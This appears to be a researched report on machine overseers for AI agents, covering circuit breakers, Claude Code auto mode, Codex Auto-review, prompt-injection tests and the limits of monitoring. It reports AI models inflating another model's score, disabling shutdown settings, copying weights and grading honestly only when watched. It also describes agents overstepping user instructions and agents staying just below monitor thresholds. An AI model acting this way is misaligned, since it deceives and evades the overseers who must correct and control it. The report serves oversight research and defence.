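Fines take effect over several rounds, which is too slow for an agent that places 20 wrong orders a minute. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, December 2025) proposes circuit breakers that slow or stop agents automatically. Possible triggers include a jump in the number of transactions between agents, unusual volatility, one group of agents taking over a resource, or agents creating new tools at an unusual rate.

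The response depends on the scale of the problem. The mildest ones make transactions more expensive or limit how often particular agents can act, and the strongest pauses all non-essential activity. For a kettle marketplace, the steps might look like this, with invented thresholds:

| What the marketplace measures | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| One agent orders at ten times its usual rate | Limit that agent to one order a minute |
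| Orders for one product triple within ten minutes | Charge a fee for each new order of that product |
| Orders triple across most products | Pause everything except essential orders and cancellations |

If the first response had taken effect one minute into the buying agent's fault, the agent would have placed 20 wrong orders in that minute and 14 more over the next 14 minutes, for a total of 34 instead of 300. No other agent would have had to stop.

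After a halt, the system escalates the problem for analysis. Full activity resumes once the overseers have classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. Stopping a group of agents also requires a record of the tasks they have delegated to others, because those tasks will otherwise continue.

Tomašev and colleagues give no thresholds for their circuit breakers and report no tests of them. They design the breakers for a market that is largely closed off from the open internet, where an operator can control every way in and out. The Cooperative AI Foundation has since called for automated containment that works at the speed of AI systems, drawing partly on lessons from financial markets.

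A circuit breaker that measures speed and volatility would probably miss price fixing, because colluding sellers change their prices slowly and rarely. One warning sign in the Cournot experiment was too little variation between firms. The marketplace needs separate measures for sudden and slow harm.

### What can stock markets teach?

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Its staff had installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still had old code, which a new type of order switched on by accident. That code did not register when an order was filled, so it kept sending more, much as the buying agent kept reordering kettles.

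A pre-trade risk check, which examines an order before it reaches the exchange, could have limited the damage. US regulators already required such checks but later found that Knight's position limits were not connected to software that could stop its orders. Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average, so an automatic stop after the first few minutes might have prevented most of the loss. A governor with a spending cap is the equivalent in an agent marketplace.

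A market-wide trading halt would not have helped. US exchanges now pause all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent, and close for the day if it falls 20 percent. The index barely moved that day, because the harm was concentrated in one firm.

Halts are more useful when automated traders are reacting to one another. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Fast trading programs contributed to the plunge by buying and reselling the same futures contracts among themselves. An automatic rule paused the main futures market for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards.

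Harm between most agents is harder to detect and stop than harm on an exchange. An exchange has known members, standard orders and one price to watch, and it can stop every trade on its own system. Agents on the open web can make deals by email or through several marketplaces, and if one marketplace halts trading, they can move to another. Monitoring a price index also can't detect a leaked customer list or a false report that a port has closed.

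### False stops and agents that avoid the trigger

A breaker that checks every minute makes 1,440 decisions a day. If it trips wrongly in 0.1 percent of them, it stops the market more than once a day on average. Real emergencies are much rarer, so most stops will be false, as with an auditor's alarms, which is a reason to start with mild responses. The enforcement software in the Cournot experiment also limited severe responses, rejecting 244 requests for a suspension because the suspicious pattern had not lasted long enough.

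A halt can do harm even when the alarm is real. It leaves work half done and may delay urgent goods such as medicine along with less urgent ones such as kettles. Someone has to decide beforehand which actions are essential enough to continue during a halt. These should include cancellations, which people need to repair the damage. Xie and colleagues also tested two other defences that worked on whole messages or on the route between agents. These kept 79 and 76 percent of results free of the planted error, but only 11 and 16 percent were both error-free and usable. A company that counted only the errors that got through could easily mistake such a defence for a success.

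When the agents restart, releasing all their waiting actions at once could trip the breaker again. If the retailer's 200 agents stop for an hour, up to 6,000 actions may be waiting, and a system that can handle 20 percent more than its usual traffic would need up to five hours to clear them. The agents should also check whether each action still makes sense, because the price or the need may have changed.

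Agents that know the threshold can change their behaviour as they approach it. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to stay just below a fixed limit, for instance by spacing out their transactions. An owner could also divide the work among several agents that each stay under the limit, so the breaker should add up activity by owner as well as by agent.

Traders who expect a halt may instead rush to sell before it begins, which brings it on sooner. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that paused trading when the main index fell 5 percent and closed the market for the day at 7 percent. It closed the market on two of its first four days. Regulators then suspended it, partly because they believed investors were rushing to sell as the threshold approached.

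Tomašev and colleagues recommend changing triggers that participants cannot see. This seems to conflict with the published graph from Pierucci and colleagues, since a penalty deters only agents that know about it. A marketplace can reconcile the two by publishing what it forbids and the penalties, but keeping the exact trigger secret. For example, it might limit an agent at a randomly chosen rate between five and ten orders a minute. Honest agents may then hit a limit they could not have foreseen, so the first time an agent hits one, it should only be slowed down, and its owner should be able to see the evidence and appeal.

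## How well have machine overseers performed in practice?

Two governors already have many real users: auto mode in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and Auto-review in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. In tests, both block most dangerous actions and rarely interrupt harmless work. But the two companies ran or commissioned most of these tests, and each governor oversees agents that work for one user or one company. The evidence on overseers of agents with different owners still comes from simulations and staged attacks.

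### How auto mode decides

Anthropic keeps a log of cases where its agents did more than they were asked to. One agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a governor tuned to stop both this kind of overeager behaviour and honest mistakes.

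Most actions never reach the governor's model, which is a classifier. Claude Code automatically allows tools that only read or search. It also allows edits to files inside the user's project, because the user can review those through version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and launching more agents. When a user turns auto mode on, Claude Code suspends very broad permissions granted earlier, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

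The classifier is a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March) that works in two stages. It first gives a one-word verdict without reasoning, under an instruction to lean towards blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, it reads the same material again, reasons step by step and gives a final verdict. The slow, expensive second stage therefore runs only on the few actions that the first flags.

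The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes the results of tool calls, because attackers plant instructions there. If a web page told the buying agent in the kettle example to send the retailer's customer list to an outside address, a classifier of this kind would not read the page, but it could still stop the agent from sending the list because the retailer never asked for that.

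The drawback is that the classifier cannot determine where a detail came from. For example, if the agent cancels order 123 and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation after testing the alternatives. The classifier caught fewer overeager actions when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. It missed the fewest overeager actions when it received only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

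A separate probe scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything that looks like a planted instruction. To succeed, an attack must fool the agent despite the probe and then produce an action that the classifier accepts.

Auto mode also covers agents that delegate work to other agents inside Claude Code. The classifier checks the task when one agent hands it over, because the second agent's instructions will look as if they came from the user. When the second agent finishes, the classifier reviews everything that agent did, but if it finds a problem, it only attaches a warning to the results.

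A blocked agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person for approval. If it is running unattended, it shuts the session down.

### The March 2026 tests of auto mode

Anthropic ran three tests of its own before the release:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
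|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode bearable to use by cutting the number of wrongly blocked calls from about 850 to about 40 out of 10,000 harmless ones. But it also more than doubles the number of overeager actions that get through. Roughly nine got through, and the second stage had released more than half of those after the first stage flagged them.

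The 17 percent figure is the most informative of these because it comes from real cases, but it is also the least certain. It is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any overeager actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user may ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent may do so by overwriting the code's shared history. The retailer would have the same problem if it told the buying agent to sort out a kettle shortage and the agent placed an $8,000 order. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no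 wording that did more good than harm.

Anthropic described the 17 percent as a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully. In the company's August 2026 comparison, paid testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did, which suggests that few people review every action that carefully.

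The March figures are for an early version of auto mode. At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments. By August, auto mode was the default on several plans, and Anthropic had started giving the classifier more facts, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. These facts help the classifier judge context without exposing it to the agent's arguments. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans, which would extend its use well beyond programming.

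Some fixed rules also apply whatever the classifier decides. A user's own list of forbidden actions holds in every mode, according to Anthropic's product documentation page *Choose a permission mode*. The classifier cannot approve sending secrets to an outside party. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit an approved folder and run local commands. It has to ask the user before doing anything outside the sandbox, such as connecting to the internet. Auto-review sends that request to a second Codex agent instead. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the working agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat an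 approval as one more obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run.

OpenAI's reviewer receives more than auto mode's classifier does. The product's documentation, *Auto-review*, lists the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results. Only the agent's hidden reasoning is left out. The reviewer can also look things up, as long as it changes nothing. The fuller record should help it tell where a detail came from, but also gives a persuasive agent or a planted instruction a way to influence it. The shorter record did better in Anthropic's test of the alternatives, but that test used a different model and product, so it doesn't show that OpenAI chose wrongly.

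OpenAI claims that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from internal use:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer | 720 |
| Approved | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

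Auto-review interrupted the user three times, while manual approval would have done so 720 times. This measures convenience, since a reviewer that approved everything would score even better.

The approval rate has a similar weakness. Trębacz and colleagues found that Auto-review approved 99.1 percent of a sample of requests that users had approved in March 2026, so it seldom blocks what a person would allow. But people approve nearly everything, so a good reviewer should perhaps have refused some of those requests.

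To measure misses, OpenAI used synthetic cases, since its own traffic contained too few dangerous ones:

| Test | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Overeager actions | 9.7% |
| Planted instructions to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data | 0.7% |
| Planted instructions of all kinds, including deletion and tampering | 9.8% |
| Hard cases from a benchmark called MonitoringBench | 3.9% |

The 0.7 percent figure excludes the categories in which the reviewer did worst. Trębacz and colleagues argue that most of the extra misses were not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer. The MonitoringBench test is fairly lenient, because the reviewer passes if it would reject at least one action in a run.

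These results can't show whether OpenAI's Auto-review is better than Anthropic's auto mode, because the companies tested them on different cases. Auto-review had the better figure, 9.7 percent compared with 17 percent, but OpenAI used synthetic cases, while Anthropic used real ones.

When the reviewer denies a request, Codex finds an acceptable alternative more than half the time. If the reviewer denies three requests in a row, or ten of the last 50, the program stops the agent's current turn. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that action for one retry. The reviewer takes the approval into account but can still refuse.

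Auto-review never examines actions inside the sandbox, which made up 93 percent of all actions in OpenAI's example. If the only copy of an important file is in the approved folder, the agent can delete it without a review. Auto mode has a similar gap for edits inside a project. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues say they are fixing these weaknesses, but do not expect any system of this kind to offer guarantees.

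### Tests by outsiders

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode for two weeks by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic and withheld others. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks that got through fell from 12 to 7 percent in Apollo's second test. That average includes attacks Anthropic had seen, but among the withheld attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. The improvement therefore seems to extend to new attacks.

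Anthropic also commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to compare both products. The testers used 72 scenarios in which outside content contained planted instructions, and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused lasting harm, such as fraud or a leak of private data.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded with all permission checks off | Attacks that succeeded with the governor on |
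|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's latest models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% (auto mode) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% (Auto-review) |

Auto mode's result mainly shows that Anthropic's models themselves resist these attacks. Almost no attack succeeded against them even with auto mode off, so there was almost nothing left for it to stop. Auto-review, by contrast, reduced the number of successful attacks from about 137 to 42 in 720 attempts, a drop of roughly 70 percent. That is useful protection, though much less than OpenAI's own tests with planted instructions suggest.

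The comparison has other limits. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, paid for it, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. The testers also gave both products the same custom-built browser tools, so the test did not cover either company's own browser safeguards.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, agrees that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions one by one. He worries less about accidents than about planted instructions, and thinks Anthropic is making big claims about the latter.

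*Ajar* (September 2026), a study Anthropic did not commission, compares auto mode with several other defences. In one scenario, where an agent had to update a rent, auto mode allowed the correct tool call and denied two slightly wrong ones. The agent's model never issued a third wrong version, so auto mode had none to judge. When the researchers put the same instructions in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call they presented. A governor built around the user's wishes should behave this way, but it gives little protection to a user who asks for the wrong thing.

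Independent tests can also measure something other than the product. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares a new approval system with auto mode, but runs Anthropic's official software with other companies' models as both the agent and the classifier. Such a test can show whether the rules and the two-stage design are sound, but not how often Anthropic's own classifier makes mistakes.

A security researcher, Johann Rehberger, also demonstrated a way to bypass auto mode in a laboratory in August 2026. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, by the security vendor Gridinsoft, points out that a five-run demonstration can prove that an attack works but can't show how likely users are to suffer one.

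### Reports from daily use

For *Running auto mode in production*, a post on Anthropic's blog, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed three of the company's customers about using auto mode at work. At Gusto, a business software company, about 10 percent of session records since mid-May included a denial by auto mode. Although Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, false alarms alone could produce the same figure. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent per call, one session in ten would contain a false alarm if each session had about 26 calls.

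The customers' habits are more revealing. An engineer at Gusto leaves auto mode and checks each tool call by hand when he works on live infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which makes self-driving technology, does the same when the agent reviews a colleague's code for him. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. All three rely on the governor when they could repair a mistake themselves, and are more careful when a mistake would affect other people. Anthropic chose these customers, so less satisfied ones may have had different experiences.

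AI reviewers also act as governors when they can stop new code from joining a company's main codebase. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes an early attempt with one model and a simple prompt, which produced vague advice and reported errors that did not exist. The company now uses up to seven specialised reviewers, including ones for security and performance. A coordinating agent removes duplicate findings, judges how serious each one is, and can block the change. Cloudflare has used the system on tens of thousands of proposed changes.

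Anthropic's Claude Code team does something similar, according to the Japanese technology site @IT, which summarised the team's October 2026 account in *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*. Several agents look for bugs in each proposed change, and others vote on whether each finding is real. Nobody can merge the change until someone has fixed or answered every finding that survives the vote. A classifier then rates the change's risk. Low-risk changes need no human approval, ordinary ones need approval from one person, and the riskiest need it from two. If a fault still gets through, engineers can switch off the new feature or undo the change.

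Between June and September 2026, the number of changes the team merged more than doubled, while the share it later had to undo fell by over 40 percent. This is one of the few results from live work that measures outcomes rather than the overseers' verdicts. But the number of changes the team had to undo may still have grown. If merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40 percent, that number rose by 20 percent. The AI reviewers may also not account for the whole drop in the share, since the agents that write the code may have improved over the same months.

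There is less published evidence on auditor agents. OpenAI (2026) uses one to investigate alerts about Codex on its employees' computers. When ordinary security software flags something suspicious, such as an unexpected network connection, the auditor reads the user's request, the agent's tool calls and the approval decisions. It then gives the security team an assessment of whether the event was normal, a harmless mistake or a real problem. OpenAI gives no figures for how often the auditor is right. Another example is METR's investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

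### An AI manager for an AI shopkeeper

Project Vend is a rare public test of an overseer outside programming. Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs had an agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's offices. In the first phase, Claudius lost money, partly because customers could easily talk it into discounts. For the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the team added a manager agent called Seymour Cash, which set targets for Claudius and ruled on its requests to treat customers generously.

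The number of discounts fell by about 80 percent, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But the manager was much less strict than the drop in discounts suggests. It refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop money too.

The shop did start to make money, but Anthropic suspected this was in spite of the manager, which sometimes spent the night exchanging messages with Claudius about "eternal transcendence". Claudius had also received a newer model, better tools for tracking costs and stock, and a procedure requiring it to check prices and delivery times before making promises. Anthropic found such procedures especially helpful.

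The trial involved only one shop and several changes were made at once, so nobody can say exactly what the manager contributed. Still, the result suggests that a company should put fixed checks in place before adding a second agent to supervise the first. A rule against selling below cost would have been cheaper than the manager, and customers could not have negotiated exceptions to it.

### Simulations and staged attacks

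None of these overseers handled agents from several owners, such as a retailer, a supplier and a carrier. Researchers have designed overseers for more varied groups of agents, but have mostly tested them on invented data. In the Cournot experiment, fines reduced collusion in a simulated market. AgentCity's main experiment is planned but has not yet been run.

Governance-as-a-Service (Gaurav, Heikkonen and Chaudhary, 2025) places a layer of rules between agents and the outside world. Each agent has a trust score that falls when it breaks a rule, and falls further for serious violations. The system uses this score to decide how strictly to treat the agent. This could suit agents whose code nobody can inspect, since the score depends only on what they do. But the researchers tested the system in simulations of writing and financial decisions, with no real money at stake.

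*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate design developed at the bank Barclays. The system first scores each agent from 0 to 1 on how independently it acts, how much it adapts and how much it remembers, and watches high-scoring agents more closely. It then follows sequences of actions. For example, if an agent starts a bank transfer, the system reports a violation unless a manager approves it within 60 seconds.

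MI9 has four levels of response, because stopping a trading agent halfway through its work could leave a bank with a risky position. The mildest level adds monitoring and human checks. The second lets the agent finish its current task but not plan a new one. The third takes away some of its tools. The last moves the agent into a simulated environment, where its actions appear to work but have no real effect.

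In 1,033 scenarios, MI9 detected 99.8 percent of violations with almost no false alarms. A combination of standard monitoring and rule software detected 94 percent. But MI9 blocked only 57.8 percent of attempted violations, so it was far weaker as a governor than as a detector. These figures are a doubtful guide to real use, because Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios, generated the logs and graded the results. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real agents are likely to be more complex and less predictable.

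In a revision dated November 2026, Gosmar and Dahl more carefully tested the sentinel agents they had proposed in 2025. They ran a listening sentinel on 1,000 synthetic messages, half of them attacks. They deliberately made the harmless half hard to classify, for instance by including messages that quoted an attack to discuss it. Two people checked a sample of the labels and almost always agreed with them.

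| Detector | Attacks caught (of 500) | False alarms (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Four rules that search for suspicious phrases | 130 | 50 |
| The model Gemma 4 | 419 | 57 |
| Gemma 4 plus the rules | 419 | 84 |
| The model Qwen3 | 217 | 11 |
| Qwen3 plus the rules and a check for unusual behaviour | 276 | 58 |

Adding the rules to Gemma 4 caught no more attacks and raised 27 false alarms, because the model had already caught every attack the rules could detect. The rules did help Qwen3, which had missed many of those attacks.

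Qwen3's default setting also understated how well it could detect attacks. When Gosmar and Dahl lowered the score at which it raised an alarm and tried the new setting on messages they had set aside for testing, it caught 69 percent of attacks instead of 40 percent. Its false alarms rose only from 1.6 to 4.1 percent. A company that compared the two models at their default settings might have rejected Qwen3 for a fault that was quick to fix.

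Even Gemma 4 would struggle with live traffic. It caught every easy attack but only 93 of 135 hard ones, and it wrongly flagged 11 percent of harmless messages. If one message in 1,000 were an attack, fewer than 1 percent of its alarms would be real. The check for unusual behaviour also raised false alarms in longer conversations. It detected 40 of 50 hostile ones, but also flagged all 25 in which someone had a good reason to repeat a question. A check like this might flag the four repeated kettle orders, but it might also flag any legitimate reorder by the retailer. Gosmar and Dahl did not test collusion or other harm involving several agents, although such harm was one of their main reasons for proposing sentinels.

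*Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) reports a test closer to the kettle companies' situation, on a working online shop with five agents. The governor follows the data that passes between the agents and can respond with increasing severity. It prevented 98.3 percent of 5,000 synthetic attacks, letting about 85 through. A governor that checked each agent only at its boundary prevented 78.8 percent, letting about 1,060 through. The median time from a violation to a response was 127 milliseconds, fast enough to hold an order before it leaves the shop.

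This result supports the idea that an overseer should follow what happens between agents. But the five agents formed a single system, so the governor could monitor all their traffic. A governor would need the consent of the retailer, the supplier and the carrier to do the same for them. The attacks were also synthetic. A more useful test for the kettle companies would let each company bring its own agent, limit what the governor may read, and include ordinary misunderstandings such as a misread "no truck available".

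## Can one AI system be trusted to watch another?

AI overseers catch many harmful actions, but they can share blind spots with the agents they watch, judge them too leniently, or fail against more capable agents. A company can reduce these risks through design but not remove them, so it also has to test its overseers and limit the damage they could do if they failed.

### Errors that overseers share

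Suppose the retailer in the kettle example has two overseers, and a harmful order gets through only if both miss it. Let m be the share of harmful orders that each one misses, and ρ the correlation between their misses. The share that gets past both is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

Here m² is what both would miss by coincidence, and the rest comes from whatever makes them fail together. If each misses 10 percent, the results are:

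| Correlation | Harmful orders that get past both | Chance that one overseer misses an order the other has missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

When the two overseers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second overseer catches slightly less than half of the harmful orders that the first one misses, even though it catches 90 percent of harmful orders overall.

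Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built on a simple way to measure this overlap:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two overseers that are each right 90 percent of the time would agree in 82 percent of cases if their errors were unrelated, with both right in 81 percent and both wrong in 1 percent. If they actually agree in 91 percent, that is 9 points above chance out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.5. For yes-or-no verdicts by two equally accurate overseers, this score equals ρ. Goel and colleagues' version also uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

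Goel and colleagues measured how similar the mistakes of 130 language models were on multiple-choice questions. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The researchers also had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others, and the judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own. For example, a judge from the Qwen family marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a larger Llama model's. When the same questions had fixed options, the small Qwen model got 41 percent right and the Llama model 51 percent. The link between similarity and marks weakened once the researchers accounted for accuracy, but remained significant for every judge.

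*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found much the same. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent by chance. On another set they did so 60 percent of the time. Here too, the more accurate models had more errors in common.

Some of this overlap comes from the questions. If a question has one very tempting wrong answer, even unrelated models will choose it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses the other models' wrong answers to estimate how tempting each option is, then compares a pair's overlap with what those estimates would predict. This correction helps show whether two models are alike, but it matters less to the retailer, because a harmful order that looks innocent to every model gets through whatever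 the reason.

These figures suggest that it is wrong to assume ρ is zero, but they cannot be used directly as values of ρ in the formula because they come from exam questions, and a governor judges actions.

### How much does variety help?

The best reply is to choose overseers that differ in their makers, methods or evidence. Variety can be worth more than accuracy. Suppose the retailer replaces its second overseer with a worse one that misses 20 percent of harmful orders, but whose misses have a correlation of only 0.1 with those of the first. With unequal miss rates the formula becomes

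m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

which gives 3.2 percent. The worse overseer lets through fewer harmful orders than the better one did at a correlation of 0.5.

The evidence for having one company's model watch another's is mostly indirect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found more overlap in errors between models with shared characteristics, so using a model from another company should help somewhat. But in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence. All four models in the comparison got six of the 46 questions wrong. The sample is small and the overlap was not statistically significant, but agreement between models from different companies does not prove that they are right.

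Goel and colleagues trained strong models on answers from weaker ones and found that the strong models improved more when the two had initially made different mistakes. This is evidence about training, so a live governor may benefit less from such differences.

Mixing methods has had uneven results. When Gosmar and Dahl added phrase-matching rules to two detectors, the rules helped one but caught nothing new for the other. The counts from Anthropic's comparison of paid testers with its classifier give a correlation of only about 0.09 between their misses. The two failed almost independently, but adding the testers hardly raised the total caught because they missed so much. A second overseer therefore has to be reasonably good at catching problems, as well as miss different ones from the first.

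Giving the overseer different evidence probably helps most, at least for faults like the repeated kettle orders, because the supplier's order book doesn't depend on the buying agent's account of what happened.

### Models that judge their own work

The simplest way to oversee an agent is to ask it whether what it just did was safe. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Attribution Bias* with ten models on coding and computer-use tasks. They asked a model to rate an action shown in a fresh conversation, and also to rate the same action in a follow-up, after it had appeared as the model's own earlier output.

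Models were often more lenient in a follow-up than in a fresh conversation. In one test, a monitor became five times as likely to approve code that followed a planted instruction. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation and at 0 in a follow-up. This leniency was greatest for bad work. In a coding test, a monitor rated a working patch above a broken one about 99 percent of the time in a fresh conversation, but 89 percent of the time when it rated its own patch in the same response that produced it.

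Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference, and giving it more time to reason also had little effect. The bias seems to come from continuing a conversation in which the model has already committed to an action. An easy remedy is to copy the action into a new conversation and ask for the review there. Auto mode and Codex's Auto-review already use a separate reviewer.

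The study also found that monitors rated other models' code almost as well in a follow-up turn as in a fresh conversation, so a developer who tested a self-monitor on a fixed set of examples would have missed most of the problem. Khullar and colleagues add that a monitor can appear to collude with an agent when it is not colluding. Their tasks were short and simple, and they don't know how large the bias is in long sessions.

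### Models that protect other models

Leniency may be worse when a bad report has consequences for another model. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested this in 2026 with seven models. A "critic" agent at a fictional company had to grade another model or manage the server that held its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model (Kahn 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*). If the critic did the job properly, the other model would be shut down. Nobody told the critic to prevent the shutdown.

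All seven models sometimes tried to protect another model from shutdown. Some inflated a failing model's score to keep it above the shutdown threshold. Others changed a settings file to disable the shutdown, or copied the model's weights to another server. Some graded honestly only when they had reason to think people were watching. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in 99.7 percent of trials when company files described a good working relationship with the other model. Gemini 3 Pro copied the weights in up to 97 percent of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse the task openly and argue that the other model deserved an appeal.

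An open refusal is much easier to manage than a false score. Dietrich (2026) points out in *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* that the operator can hear the objection and then revise the instruction or insist on it. But an overseer that refuses to report failures still isn't doing its job.

The size of the effect, its cause, and whether it would occur in real work are all disputed. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, repeated the main tests with five of the models and confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios, but not its size. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, while the rate for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash on its own unchanged set-up, perhaps because Google had altered the model. The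 99.7 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to what that model does now.

Google DeepMind had found that models' resistance to their own shutdown in earlier reports depended largely on prompts that stressed how important the goal was. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley study, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. Her team also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied weights when it ran in software that companies use to build real agents. Still, the scenarios involved a fictional company and an unusually stark choice. Deciding whether to allow an order for 400 kettles doesn't affect whether another model survives, so these rates are weak evidence of how a governor would handle ordinary vetoes.

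The researchers told Fortune (2026) that the cause might be either a general aversion to harming other agents or "something resembling AI solidarity". The replication favours the first explanation. Its researchers replaced the failing model with a human employee who would be fired for a low score, and the four models they tested protected the person about as much as they had protected the AI. This eases the concern about AI solidarity, but an auditor that softens its reports to avoid harming others is still unreliable.

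The replication also found no simple way to choose a safe model. Within one family, larger models generally protected other models less, though not consistently. More reasoning increased this protection in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in GPT-5.2. A language model did much of the scoring in both studies, which adds some doubt to all the figures.

The evidence on whether AI agents are lenient with each other is mixed. *The Troy Moment* (2026) cites a study of large groups of research agents. Cheating methods spread through the agents' shared files, but other agents began, unprompted, to report the cheating and enforce the rules. By contrast, Project Vend's manager agent granted most requests for leniency.

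Dietrich proposes hiding the models' names from the overseer while keeping them in a log for later audits. He has not tested this, and the results above suggest it would help little, since models protected human employees too. Hiding the working relationship and the consequences would probably help more. If the retailer's auditor only has to say whether each of 20 orders followed the policy, separate software can count the failures and apply the threshold for suspension. The auditor then has no score to inflate, although it could still misreport individual orders. The overseer should also have no write access to the settings that control a shutdown. This restriction would have prevented the tampering in the experiments, whatever its cause.

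### Overseers weaker than the agents they watch

If agents keep improving, a company may end up using an older or cheaper model to watch a more capable one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how often such an overseer would succeed. They treated oversight as a game between a guard and an opponent that tries to get past it, and rated both on the Elo scale, which chess players use. If the opponent's rating is d points higher than the guard's, the guard wins with probability

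1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

Players with equal Elo ratings each win half the time. A guard rated 200 points below its opponent wins about 24 percent of games, and one rated 400 points below wins about 9 percent.

Each model has one rating as a guard and another as an opponent. Engels and colleagues compared these with the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. They expected a model's rating in the game to stay flat while the model is too weak to play at all, rise steadily once its general ability passes some level, and level off when it plays as well as anyone can.

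They then had models play four games. The last column of the table gives the estimated success rate of oversight when the opponent's general ability is 400 points higher than the first guard's, with the best number of steps in a chain of guards.

| Game | The guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five players have to find the one secret enemy among them | Helps both, and guards more | 13.5% |
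| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Helps the judge, but not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden flaw in a program | Helps both, and opponents more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a fictional AI from escaping | Helps the guard, but not the escaping AI | 9.4% |

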